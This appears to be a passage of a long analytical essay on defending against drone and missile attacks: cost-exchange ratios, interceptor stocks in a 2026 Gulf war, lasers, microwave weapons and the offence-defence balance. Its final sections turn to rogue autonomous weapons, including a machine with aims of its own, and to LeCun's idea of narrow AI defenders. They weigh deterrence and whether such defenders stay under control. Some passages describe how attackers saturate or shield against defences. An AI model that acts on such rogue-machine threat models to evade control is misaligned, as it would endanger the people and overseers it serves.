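During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled continuous fire by assuming that each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units shooting at it. In this model, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. If 200 machines fight 100 identical ones to the end, about 173 of the larger force survive (the square root of 200² − 100²). The smaller force would need machines four times as effective to have an even chance.

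This square law applies when every unit can aim at any enemy unit and picks a new target after each kill. It would fit two large groups of reusable armed drones fighting each other in open sky. It doesn't apply when only a few units can fight at a time, or when they fire blindly into an area. It also doesn't fit a Shahed attack, because Shaheds arrive in salvos and usually don't shoot at the defenders.

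Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that soldiers now need both Hughes's equations and Lanchester's law, in different places. Where the enemy's drones can find and hit them, Hughes's equations favour spreading out. Once troops have suppressed those drones and are close enough to assault a position, Lanchester's law favours concentrating. Concentrating too early gives the drones a large target.

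### The cost of stopping a Shahed

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop one weapon, divided by what that weapon cost the attacker. A ratio above 1 means the defender spends more than the attacker.

A Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000 to build and a Patriot interceptor about $4 million, according to Fortune (2026). Ukraine's interceptor drones typically cost $2,000 to $4,000 and succeed more than 60% of the time, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. The table below uses $35,000 for a Shahed and $3,000 for an interceptor drone. At a 60% success rate, each kill takes an average of 1.7 interceptor launches. The gun figures are assumptions of 500 machine-gun rounds at $5 each, or 40 airburst shells at $600 each, for every drone destroyed.

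| Weapon | Spent per Shahed stopped | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, two missiles | $8 million | 229 |
| Patriot, one missile | $4 million | 114 |
| 35 mm gun with airburst shells | $24,000 | 0.7 |
| Interceptor drone | $5,000 | 0.14 |
| Heavy machine gun | $2,500 | 0.07 |

The row for two Patriots is realistic because crews commonly fire several interceptors at one target (TWZ, *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones During Epic Fury*). Some interceptor drones are cheaper than the table assumes. *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) describes models that would lower the ratio to about 0.05.

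These figures cover only ammunition, not radars, vehicles and crews. Those other costs matter most for guns, because short-range weapons have to be stationed in many places. The figures also apply only to real Shaheds. Against a $5,000 decoy, the interceptor drone only breaks even.

Cheap interceptors don't prevent saturation either. Suppose 20 crews each have time to launch three interceptor drones before an attack arrives. At a 60% success rate, the crews stop about 36 attackers, even if they have thousands more interceptors in a warehouse.

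The attacker's costs change too. Ведмеденко (2026) argues in *Шахед* that Ukraine's defences are improving faster than the Shahed, forcing Russia into upgrades that make the drone much more expensive. This is a success for the defenders because the same budget then buys fewer drones, but the upgrades can also push the defenders towards more expensive weapons. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*, puts the cost of stopping a jet-powered Shahed between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon.

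Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, told senators in May that the United States had "flipped the cost curve in many ways". According to the Washington Examiner's *US has 'flipped the cost curve' in countering Iranian drones*, he said this was because Iran had moved from $35,000 drones to sophisticated jet-powered ones, and because American forces were sending cheap attack drones of their own, which Iran had to use expensive weapons to stop.

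The first reason improves the cost ratio without saving the defender any money. Even if an Iranian drone now cost $200,000, a Patriot fired at it would cost 20 times as much. The second makes Iran spend more on its own defence, which helps the American side in a long war but doesn't make Iranian drones any cheaper to shoot down.

### What the shot protects

A missile can be worth firing to save a transformer even if it costs far more than the drone, but the calculation has to allow for misses. If the drone would do $10 million of damage on average, a $4 million missile with an 80% chance of stopping it prevents an average of $8 million of damage. If the drone is heading for an empty field, even a $3,000 interceptor isn't worth using.

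After the 12-day war with Iran in June 2025, Israel's defence ministry estimated that air defences had prevented $15 billion of damage, seven times as much as Iran caused, according to JNS. The ministry has an interest in a high figure, but Israel could have spent several billion dollars on interceptors and still saved money.

However, firing a missile today leaves one fewer for later attacks. If the crew protecting the transformer has one Patriot missile left, and a ballistic missile may hit an apartment block before the next delivery, firing at the drone could be a serious mistake. It would take away the apartment block's protection, which may be worth far more than $4 million.

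### Why stocks can matter more than price

In the example of the ten substations, suppose the defenders have 60 interceptors that never miss, and 20 drones attack every night. The defenders stop every drone for three nights. On the fourth they have no interceptors left, and the drones disable five substations. The price of an interceptor does not affect this result, because a defender with unlimited money would lose the same five substations if the factory needed a month to deliver more.

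According to estimates by CSIS, a Washington research institute, the United States had about 2,300 Patriot interceptors before the 2026 war with Iran and 1,030 when a ceasefire began 39 days later. Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* puts production at about 650 a year, half of which go to other countries. That leaves about 325 a year for the United States, so replacing the roughly 1,270 interceptors used up in those 39 days would take almost four years.

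More spending increases the supply of interceptors only slowly. In July the US Army awarded Lockheed Martin, which makes Patriot interceptors, a contract worth up to $58.6 billion, according to Army Times (2026). The company plans to raise production to 2,000 a year. But Park argues that the problem now is time rather than money, and he expects the large order in the 2027 budget to start arriving only in May 2029.

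Stocks of larger interceptors were smaller still. THAAD, an American system that stops ballistic missiles at greater heights than Patriot, fired 198 interceptors in the war's first 16 days, according to an estimate in Small Wars Journal. Those 198 cost about $3 billion, and Lockheed makes about 96 a year. The navy's SM-3 interceptors cost $28.7 million each. American ships used between 130 and 250 out of 410, according to Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Munitions Problem* (2026).

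Cheap interceptors are better suited to mass production. Ukraine made more than 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, and by that December its army was receiving nearly 950 a day, more than the number of Patriot interceptors Lockheed normally makes in a year. Interceptor drones can't stop ballistic missiles, but they can destroy Shaheds, which leaves fewer for Patriot crews to consider.

Attackers can mass-produce drones as well. According to President Zelenskyy, captured documents show that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and similar weapons in 2027 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). If each weapon cost $200,000, which is only a guess, that would pay for 60,000. The same money would buy 3,000 Patriot interceptors, if manufacturers could make that many in time.

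### The Gulf war of 2026

The war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader. Iran retaliated against Israel, American bases and the Arab states of the Gulf. CSIS counted 867 drones and 339 missiles on 1 March alone, then between 190 and 392 weapons a day for the rest of the week. About 71% of the week's weapons were drones, and Iran aimed more than half of the total at the United Arab Emirates.

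According to the first official figures, collected by Reuters (2026), the Emirates had detected 812 drones by 3 March and intercepted 755 of them (93%). The other 57 fell inside the country. Of 186 ballistic missiles, the Emirates intercepted 172, while 13 fell into the sea and one landed on its territory. Qatar stopped 98 of 101 ballistic missiles but only 24 of 39 drones, even though drones are cheaper weapons.

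By the ceasefire on 8 April, Emirati defences had "engaged" 2,256 drones, 537 ballistic missiles and 26 cruise missiles, according to the state news agency WAM (2026). The attacks had injured 224 people. In *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test*, Fainberg and Fadlon treat the weapons engaged as intercepted and put the interception rate consistently above 95%, but add that wartime censorship makes this hard to verify. The Emirates had also cut back on publishing interception rates in March, according to Breaking Defense (2026). If 2,256 drones were 95% of the total, about 120 got through.

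Even allowing for some official optimism, this is strong evidence that defenders can cope with large numbers of weapons. A small country faced thousands of them in less than six weeks. Its defences did not collapse in the opening wave, and most of its infrastructure and financial business kept going.

The Emirates also had advantages that few defenders would have against a rogue weapon. It was rich, it had spent years buying defences against Iran, and it had American help. The drones came from a known direction across the water and took at least half an hour to arrive, since Iran is about 60 miles away at the closest point and a Shahed flies at 50 metres a second. None of this would help against drones launched from a lorry in Dubai.

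According to Cooper's *Statement for the Record* (2026), American, Israeli and Arab forces across the region intercepted more than 6,000 attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles before the ceasefire. He doesn't say how many Iran launched, so his totals don't give an interception rate. Kuwaiti crews also mistook three American F-15E fighters for hostile aircraft and shot them down, an expensive repeat of the friendly-fire Patriot shootings of 2003.

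Destroying weapons before launch leaves fewer for the defences to stop. Cooper reports more than 1,450 strikes on Iranian arms factories and about 800 on drone units and stores, and says the campaign damaged or destroyed over 85% of Iran's industry for missiles, drones and warships. In May he judged that Iran could no longer project power across the region. That judgement was too confident. *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) reports that by late July Iran was attacking with a mix of drones and advanced ballistic missiles while American interceptors ran short. In November the head of the Gulf Cooperation Council told the UN that Iran had fired more than 7,000 missiles and drones at Gulf states since the war began (Kossaify, 2026, *Iran fired over 7,000 missiles and drones at Gulf nations*).

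The title of Turse's article overstates the evidence. Park reports in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that interception rates were still high that July, though some attacks caused casualties and extensive damage to bases. The American stock of Patriot interceptors had fallen to between 759 and 827 by 27 July. Park thought the shortage of interceptors might force commanders to take more risks when choosing which weapons to intercept.

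The depletion of interceptors seems to have affected the course of the war even though saturation did not defeat the defences. Crissy (2026), in *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause*, links that summer's pause in the fighting to Pentagon warnings about Patriot and THAAD stocks. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* also says that the shortage had reportedly become a major element in the president's decisions. Iran could achieve this even if most of its drones were stopped, as long as the defenders kept firing.

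### Lasers

A laser weapon uses electricity instead of missiles, so it can keep firing as long as it has power and cooling. The British government puts the cost of a shot from its DragonFire laser at about £10. Excluding the price of the laser itself, that makes the cost-exchange ratio against a Shahed about 0.0004.

A laser can be saturated all the same, because it needs time to burn through each target, known as the dwell time. The number of drones it can stop in one attack is roughly:

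drones stopped = (effective range ÷ drone speed) ÷ (dwell time + time to switch targets)

Suppose that a laser has a range of 3 kilometres, needs five seconds to destroy a drone and takes two seconds to turn to the next one. Drones approaching at 50 metres a second are within range for 60 seconds, so the laser can stop eight. If 20 arrive together, 12 get through. At 140 metres a second, they are within range for 21 seconds, and the laser can stop three.

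Doubling the laser's power would halve the dwell time to two and a half seconds, but switching between targets would still take two seconds. The laser would stop 13 of the slow drones instead of eight.

The same laser does much better against drones that arrive one at a time. If one came every ten seconds, the laser could destroy them all for as long as it had power, while a missile battery would soon run out of missiles. Lasers therefore work well against attacks that would exhaust a defender's ammunition, but less well against many drones arriving at once.

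Range and weather reduce these numbers. A beam spreads as it travels, so at twice the distance it covers about four times the area and the same burn takes about four times as long. Haze also absorbs and scatters the light. If haze removes half the beam's power in every kilometre, an eighth is left after three kilometres, and a burn that takes five seconds in clear air would take 40 if the drone stayed at that distance. The burn time falls as the drone comes closer, but the laser has still lost most of its useful range. Thick fog or cloud can stop it working, and an attacker can wait for bad weather.

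A few laser weapons are in service in 2026. Israel's forces received their first operational Iron Beam, a laser of about 100 kilowatts, in December 2025. They had already shot down dozens of drones with weaker lasers in 2024, during the war with Hezbollah. South Korea began deploying a short-range laser against small drones in late 2024. The US Navy has a laser called HELIOS on the destroyer *Preble*, and the US Army has used small numbers of lasers overseas. Britain doesn't plan to put its DragonFire laser on a warship until 2027.

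Moving lasers around has proved difficult. The US Army sent four armoured vehicles with 50-kilowatt lasers to the Middle East in 2024. Its head of procurement, Doug Bush, told senators that heat, the amount of electronics and wear on a moving vehicle were causing problems. A fixed laser beside a power station avoids most of these problems, but an attacker can find out where it is.

### Microwave weapons

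A high-power microwave weapon sends out a strong pulse of radio energy that creates currents in a drone's wiring and disrupts or burns out its electronics. Unlike a jammer, it doesn't depend on the drone receiving a signal, so it can work on an autonomous weapon with no radio link. It can also affect every drone in its beam at once. In Hughes's equation, that greatly increases the number of shots the defence can stop, provided the drones are close together.

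In August 2025 the American company Epirus tested its Leonidas microwave weapon at Camp Atterbury, an army training site in Indiana. The weapon disabled all 61 drones it faced that day, including 49 at once. British soldiers had tested another microwave weapon, RapidDestroyer, in Wales. It defeated two swarms in a single engagement and more than 100 drones over all the trials. The British government says it has a range of up to a kilometre and costs 10 pence a shot.

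These are very good results, but disabling 49 out of 49 drones is weaker evidence than it appears because the drones weren't independent trials. The same weapon hit them all under the same conditions. If they were also of the same type, the test is closer to one trial than to 49, and a different drone might have survived every time. Had the drones been independent, the result would have been good evidence against a survival rate much higher than 6%, since at 6% the weapon would disable all 49 only about one time in 20.

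*Countering the Swarm* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, raises a similar concern about American testing in general. It judges microwaves the technology most capable of defeating swarms, but warns that the Pentagon often tests defences on unrealistic copies of enemy drones and that its tests of electromagnetic weapons are crude. It says this testing creates "a false sense of confidence".

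An attacker can protect a drone by enclosing its electronics in metal and filtering the cables. The pulse's power falls with the square of distance, so a shield that lets through 1% of the power cuts the weapon's range to a tenth. A weapon that works at one kilometre against an unshielded drone would work only within 100 metres against a shielded one.

At that distance, disabling the drone may not save the target. If a drone flying 100 metres up at 50 metres a second simply drops, it takes about 4.5 seconds to fall and travels another 225 metres forward. It could still hit the power station, and a mechanical fuse might still set off its explosive. An unshielded drone disabled a kilometre away would come down well short of the station.

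Good shielding is hard to make cheaply. It adds weight, and a microwave pulse can enter through the openings a drone needs for its cameras and motor cables. The attacker may also not know how much shielding is enough without a similar weapon to test it against. A Shahed can carry more metal than a small quadcopter, so microwaves may work best against the small drones that are hardest to find.

Attackers can also spread their drones out. A beam 10 degrees wide is about 175 metres across at a range of one kilometre. If drones arrived together from every side, the weapon would have to turn through up to 36 positions. At one second per position, it would have covered only 20 positions by the time drones flying at 50 metres a second had crossed that kilometre and reached it. A second weapon facing the other way would be enough in this example, but not against faster drones.

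Short range makes microwaves impractical for covering a whole city. A weapon that reaches one kilometre in every direction protects about three square kilometres, so Kyiv would need about 270 of them even if their coverage never overlapped. The US Army paid about $66 million for its first four Leonidas weapons. At that price, 270 would cost about $4.5 billion. The weapons might be worth their price at air bases and power stations, but $4.5 billion is a lot to spend protecting one city from one class of weapon. The beam can also damage the defenders' own electronics, including their interceptor drones.

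Microwave weapons were less established than lasers when the war began. The US Army had only prototypes, and in September 2025 CNAS was still urging the Pentagon to move the technology into regular procurement. Fainberg and Fadlon list neither lasers nor microwave weapons among the Emirati defences. According to TWZ, Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who is in charge of the US Army's missile defence, said in August 2026 that "interceptors alone won't do it" and called for more electronic warfare and beam weapons.

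Beam weapons also do little about ballistic missiles, which caused much of the shortage. A warhead that can survive the heat of re-entry is hard to burn through in the few seconds available, and one with ruined electronics still falls on the city below. Park sees no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD against them. Laser and microwave weapons can best help a Patriot crew by destroying drones, so that the crew still has interceptors when ballistic missiles arrive.

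## The offence-defence balance and what AI does to it

Some new technologies, such as cheap interceptor drones, help defenders, while others, such as jet engines for Shahed drones, help attackers. Political scientists use the offence-defence balance to compare what attackers must spend to succeed with what defenders must spend to stop them. If AI shifted the balance far enough towards defence, defenders could afford to stop most rogue weapons, even if they could not stop every one.

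### What the balance measures

The American political scientist Robert Jervis set out the modern version of the offence-defence balance in 1978. According to *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), he separated the question of how much a dollar spent on attack achieves against a dollar spent on defence from the question of how much a side gains by moving first.

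Jervis cared about the balance because of the security dilemma, in which a country that arms to protect itself frightens its neighbours into arming too. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending, because every neighbour's army is then a serious threat and waiting is dangerous. When defending is easier, countries can protect themselves without alarming each other much. A later paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, complicates this with a model in which two countries choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, but worst somewhere in the middle, not when attack has the largest advantage.

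Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann narrowed the definition in 1998. They treated the advantage of striking first as a separate subject and defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If the defender's army cost $1 billion and an invader would need a $3 billion army, the balance is 3 to 1. A higher number is better for the defender.

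The offence-defence balance compares everything the two sides need for a whole result, whereas the cost-exchange ratio covers a single weapon. The balance therefore depends on what the attacker wants. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that a balance always belongs to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of opponents, so a weapon doesn't have one by itself. Suppose 100 drones attack a city and the defence stops 95 of them. The remaining five may be enough to wreck one transformer, but they are nowhere near enough to make the city surrender.

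### The objections of Lieber and Biddle

Some scholars, including Keir Lieber and Stephen Biddle, doubt that technology shifts the balance much. *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) discusses both critics.

Lieber argues that most weapons are not offensive or defensive in themselves. A tank can lead an invasion or block one. In 1940 German tanks helped defeat France in six weeks, but France and its allies had at least as many tanks as Germany, and some of theirs had thicker armour. Even if tanks favoured attack, that would not explain why only Germany used them so well.

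Biddle objects that how armies use their forces matters more than what they own. In the spring of 1918, after more than three years of deadlock in the trenches, German troops broke through the British line and advanced about 40 miles in two weeks. They mostly used kinds of weapon that both sides already had. The difference was in their methods, which included short, intense bombardments and small groups of infantry that went round strongpoints instead of attacking them.

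Calcara and colleagues accept much of this for war on land but think it applies less in the air. The sky has few hiding places, so an aircraft's survival depends more on its technology. Offensive and defensive equipment are also easier to tell apart, since an air-defence radar cannot be used to bomb a city. This distinction holds for radars and heavy bombers but is less clear for small drones, because some interceptor drones closely resemble the small attack drones that soldiers fly into vehicles.

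Biddle's point is a reason to doubt that any one invention will settle whether people can stop rogue machines. A good interceptor operated by a badly trained crew may do no better than the Patriots that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

### Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion

Garfinkel and Dafoe use a contest success function, a rule that turns both sides' investments into an expected result:

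expected success of the attack = *F*(*A*, *D*)

Here *A* is the attacker's investment and *D* is the defender's. Investment can be money or forces. Success can be a probability, such as the chance of destroying a bridge, or an amount, such as the area captured.

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that doubling the forces on both sides can change who has the advantage. Older definitions of the offence-defence balance often assumed a fixed ratio, so that if $3 million of attacking forces could just beat $1 million of defending forces, $6 million would just beat $2 million.

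Their main example is an invasion across a border with several points where the attacker could break through. It works like this:

1. The defenders don't know where the attack will come, so they spread their soldiers evenly.
2. The attackers do know, so they fill as many points as they can with as many soldiers as can usefully fight there.
3. Defenders have the advantage of cover, so each one uses up more than one attacker.
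4. The attackers left over at each point break through, and the model adds them up.

Garfinkel and Dafoe plot a version with ten points, in which each defender uses up two attackers. The results below assume that at most 1,000 soldiers can usefully fight at one point.

| Defenders in total | Defenders at each point | Soldiers who break through if the attacking army is the same size | Attackers needed for 1,000 to break through |
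|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 800 | 1,400 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 1,200 | 2,800 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 800 | 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0 | Impossible |

When both armies have 1,000 soldiers, the attackers send everyone to one point, lose 200 to the 100 defenders there, and get 800 through. When both have 2,000, the attackers fill two points and get 600 through at each. At first, growth helps the attackers because they can exploit more weak points. But the number of defenders at each point also grows. Once there are 500 at each, they can stop the 1,000 attackers who fit there, and no attacking army, however large, can get through.

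The last column shows how many soldiers the attacker needs per defender to get 1,000 through. The ratio is 1.4 with 1,000 defenders, 0.9 with 2,000 and 1.25 with 4,000. The balance therefore shifts towards attack and then back towards defence, without any new technology. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

They found the same pattern when they allowed for reinforcements and more realistic losses. A more complicated model that Biddle and others built in 1991, with several dozen inputs, also predicts it. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the pattern with the Normandy landings of 1944, when the Allies kept the German army spread out by misleading it about where they would land. They suggest that the Germans could have defended every beach they thought likely if both sides had had far larger forces, which is plausible but can't be tested.

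The pattern also appears in a simple model of the search for software flaws, which AI is already speeding up. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently. If each side finds one, the attackers have on average 0.9 flaws that the defenders missed. This average rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all ten.

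### Whether drone swarms fit the model

AI could increase the number of drones in an attack because an autonomous drone doesn't need its own pilot. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, argue that growth in numbers is easier to analyse than a new kind of weapon. They expect larger swarms to help attackers at first, but think defensive swarms might win if the numbers grew enough. They make such forecasts cautiously, noting that before the First World War most analysts failed to see how much machine guns and barbed wire already favoured defence.

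In their longer paper, they list four conditions that together produce the pattern:

- A place with the fullest possible defence is almost completely safe.
- With enough investment, the defender can give every place the fullest possible defence.
- With less investment, the attacker can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds in any one place, and fails if it fails everywhere.

Drones clearly meet the condition about gaps, as Ukraine showed when it exploited one in the middle of Russia in its Spiderweb attack. If the aim is to cause damage, they also meet the condition about success in one place, since one wrecked power station is a loss even if nine others survive. The harder questions are whether a full defence works and whether anyone can provide it everywhere.

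Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence can ever reach this stage. In the model they use for it, the expected number of hits is:

hits = *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

Here *A* is the number of attacking missiles, *D* the number of interceptors, *P* the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and *Q* the chance that a surviving missile hits. Suppose *P* is 70%, every surviving missile hits, and the defender fires two interceptors at each missile. Then 100 missiles land nine hits, and 1,000 missiles land 90. The defender suffers ten times the damage even though it also fires ten times as many interceptors. A complete wall of interceptors might prevent that, but the interceptors would get in each other's way.

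They think drones have a better chance of forming such a wall because drones can hover, coordinate closely and fight several attackers in turn. They call this outcome "plausible but far from certain". Ukraine's interceptor drones fit the idea only partly because most of them, like missiles, destroy themselves on impact.

The model also depends heavily on the limit on how many attackers can fit at one point. Without that limit, an attacker with an army the same size as the defender's could send all of it to one point, and 80% would get through whether each side had 1,000 soldiers or a million. Soldiers crowding onto a beach soon reach the limit, but drones have far more room and can arrive from every direction and in waves. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has only one round. They expect that adding more would not usually change the pattern, though they hadn't studied this in depth. More rounds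 could matter a great deal when interceptors work only once, because the first wave uses up interceptors that the second would have faced.

Even so, full coverage may be feasible for a short list of targets. Suppose that no more than 50 drones can attack a power station at once and that each interceptor has a 60% chance of stopping one. Stopping all 50 would then take about 84 interceptors on average. A country with 1,000 such sites would need 84,000, fewer than Ukraine made in 2025. It would also need crews at every site, and reserves for the next wave and for attacks in which the interceptors did worse than average. But this is an industrial problem that a determined government could solve.

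It could not solve the problem in the same way for people, because a weapon that attacks any group of them could strike on any street or playground. Defenders would stay much longer, perhaps permanently, in the early part of the model, where growth helps the attacker.

### Calcara and colleagues' test of large drones

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) tested the belief that drones favour attack. It examined three wars that commentators had often presented as proof: the campaign for western Libya in 2019 and 2020, the Syrian civil war, and the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh. If drones gave attackers an advantage anywhere, it should have shown up in these wars.

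The researchers looked for any of three signs: attackers losing few drones over enemy territory, drones hitting well-defended targets, or drones systematically destroying air defences. The study covers drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms at take-off, such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which fires missiles and flies home.

In Libya, the UN-recognised government lost 22 of its 24 drones between early 2019 and mid-2020, while its opponents lost between a third and a half of theirs. Losses depended largely on who had good air defences. The government's drones did badly against Russian-made Pantsir systems until November 2019, when Turkey sent missile batteries and powerful jamming equipment. The missiles then brought down the opponents' drones, and the jammers disrupted the opponents' radars so that the government's drones could attack again. In May 2020 the opponents' air-defence crews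 switched off their radars, used cameras instead and shot down several Turkish drones, but this came too late to affect the campaign.

The results in Syria were more mixed. Syrian forces shot down ten Turkish drones within a few days in March 2020, and Russian defences disabled more than 150 drones of various sizes between 2018 and 2020. But drones also destroyed some of the Russian-made air defences. Calcara and colleagues blame those losses mainly on how the crews used their equipment.

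In Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan's TB2 drones destroyed Armenian air defences and then attacked ground troops. *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* attributes this success to obsolete Armenian equipment and Turkish jamming. More advanced Armenian defences eventually stopped the drone campaign, but too late to matter.

The study concludes that drones did not favour attack in these wars. Results depended on skilled crews, electronic warfare and air defence, much as Biddle would expect. This conclusion is reasonable, and the loss of 22 drones makes it hard to argue that they were unstoppable. But in both Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, the side facing TB2s had already lost by the time it learned to shoot them down. So although these cases are good evidence that people can destroy large drones, they offer little evidence that people will do so in time.

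The companion paper examines the engineering. Its title refers to the British politician Stanley Baldwin, who told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". Calcara and colleagues checked three features that supposedly let drones do the same:

- **Small size.** Large drones aren't especially small. A TB2 has a wingspan of 12 metres, compared with 9.5 for an F-16 fighter.
- **Low flight.** Radars on masts, hills and aircraft can see much of what a radar on the ground misses, and jets and cruise missiles could already fly low.
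- **Slow flight.** Radars often ignore slow objects, but operators can change the filters, and a slow aircraft is within reach of simple guns.

None of the three gave current drones a reliable advantage over a modern network of radars and missiles. The early months of the 2022 war in Ukraine fitted this finding, when Russia shot down eight or nine of Ukraine's roughly 20 TB2 drones. The researchers were more cautious about future drones. They expected stealthy ones to be expensive and defences to improve, but accepted that very large numbers of drones might still favour attack.

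The study cannot settle what has happened since, because it excludes the lighter drones that matter most now, such as the Shahed, which weighs about 200 kilograms, and quadcopters, which weigh far less. The study's test of losses doesn't suit these weapons either. Losing 22 of 24 aircraft is a disaster if they are supposed to return, but one-way drones never return, so an attacker may be satisfied if two of the 24 get through.

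### The front line and the deep strike

In 2025 and 2026, drones helped armies in Ukraine hold ground and made it cheap to strike far behind the front, so an assessment of the offence-defence balance has to count both effects.

Near the front, drones watch the ground for miles on both sides, so an army that gathers a large force in one place gives them an easy target. Davis calls this a "mass effect".

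Garfinkel and Dafoe's model helps to explain why this favours defence. Suppose drones reduce the number of soldiers who can usefully gather at one point from 1,000 to 500. The defenders then need only 250 soldiers at each of the ten points to stop any attack, or 2,500 along the whole border instead of 5,000. The example omits much, including the drones that kill soldiers in trenches and cut off their supplies, and the mines and artillery that have done much to slow advances in Ukraine. But it shows how a weapon that anyone can use to attack may still help the defender more.

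The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* reports that the military analyst Amos Fox considers drones strategically irrelevant in long land campaigns because they can't take or hold territory, seal borders or protect a population. This goes too far. A drone can't occupy a trench, but a few soldiers with many drones can hold one that might otherwise need many soldiers.

Deep strikes pass over the front line. In the last week of November 2026, Ukraine stopped 83% of Russia's drones, but about 325 got through. Commanders would call off an invasion if they lost 83% of their soldiers at the border, but losing the same share of its drones can be acceptable to an attacker that only wants to damage power stations.

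The wider effects of the strikes are less certain. CNAS (2024) found no clear evidence that Russia's long-range attacks were weakening public support for the war in Ukraine. But it found that one-way drones used up Ukraine's interceptors and revealed where its air defences were, and that the attacks might be drawing scarce air defences away from the front. A missile battery that guards a city can't also protect soldiers a hundred miles away. Cheap long-range strikes can therefore weaken a front line, even though drones also help to defend it.

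### Whether the balance applies to a rogue weapon

Glaser and Kaufmann's definition concerns taking territory, but a rogue weapon may do harm without taking any. Garfinkel and Dafoe's version is easier to adapt, because success can mean any kind of harm. How well it fits depends on why the weapon is rogue. It fits poorly if a drone has malfunctioned, because there is no opponent and the owner only needs to know whether anything available can stop the drone. It fits well if someone has captured the weapon, because that person is an ordinary opponent with a budget. It also fits a machine with aims of its own, provided the machine controls money, factories or existing weapons.

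A rogue weapon that doesn't seize territory also avoids some of the difficulties of attack. Invaders have to leave cover, advance against people who are dug in, and then hold the ground they take. A drone attacking a crowd in the open doesn't have to do any of this.

A rogue may also need to succeed only once. In the missile example, with two interceptors for every attacker, 9% of the attackers get through. An enemy that needs 50 hits to shut down an electricity grid has to launch about 560 weapons, while a rogue that needs one hit has to launch about 11 against the same defence. The rogue's chance of success also grows with time. If the defence stops 99% of attacks and the rogue can make one every week, it has about a 41% chance of succeeding at least once within a year.

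Governments usually rely on deterrence as well as interception to prevent attacks. Deterrence means persuading an opponent that it would lose more than it gained by attacking. Suppose a government has an even chance of carrying out a successful strike, which would gain it 10 points, but also an 80% chance of suffering retaliation, which would lose it 50. On average, it would gain 5 points and lose 40, so it holds back. The threat of retaliation would not deter an attacker with nothing to lose, because it would still expect to gain 5 points.

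Better defences reduce that attacker's expected gain without making it negative. If they cut the chance of success from 50% to 1%, the average gain falls from 5 points to 0.1, so attacking is still worthwhile if an attempt uses up nothing. In practice attempts use up drones, so a strong defence may protect its own target by diverting the attacker to an easier one.

Deterrence can work on people who capture or misuse an autonomous weapon, though not on a weapon that malfunctions. It won't work on people who expect to die anyway or think nobody will identify them. The stray drones over the Baltic states show how hard identification can be, since governments still disagree about whether Russia steered them there.

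Zador's protector robots might deter a machine with aims of its own, but only if people knew what things it valued, could threaten those things, and offered it a way to avoid the punishment. If they intended to destroy the machine whatever it did, the threat would give it no reason to hold back.

Governments are likely to be much richer than most rogues, which is a large advantage for defenders that the offence-defence balance leaves out because it is a ratio. Suppose a rogue controls $10 million worth of drones, and defenders must spend ten times as much to protect a target. A government could afford $100 million to protect one power station. But if it didn't know which of 100 places the rogue would attack, it would need $10 billion to protect them all, which is more than most countries spend on their armed forces in a year.

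## Using AI defenders against rogue machines

Defenders would not need to guard every target if they could send a machine to find and destroy the rogue one first. In 2019 LeCun argued that a machine built only to do this would win every time, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

LeCun had given a fuller version in a Facebook post, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. LeCun pointed out that a $30 toy can beat people at chess, so engineers already know how to build superhuman machines for narrow tasks. If someone built a malevolent general AI, others could build a narrow one solely to destroy it. The narrow AI would devote all its power to that goal, while the general one would have to spend some of its resources on taking over the world. Muehlhauser left the proposal unanswered because LeCun had labelled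 the post "not being really serious", a label the 2019 version did not carry.

The argument needs five premises:

1. Specialised systems beat general ones.
2. The defender has at least similar resources.
3. The defender exists before anyone needs it.
4. The law allows it to act.
5. It stays under its owners' control.

LeCun's point about divided effort is separate from the claim about specialists. Suppose each side has 1,000 computers and the rogue machine uses 600 of its own for other aims, leaving 400 against the defender's 1,000. But the rogue machine could put off its other aims until it was safe, making the sides equal again. Defence also depends on resources other than computing power. More computers would not have supplied the Patriot interceptors that Ukraine lacked in the autumn of 2026.

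### Why a specialist might win

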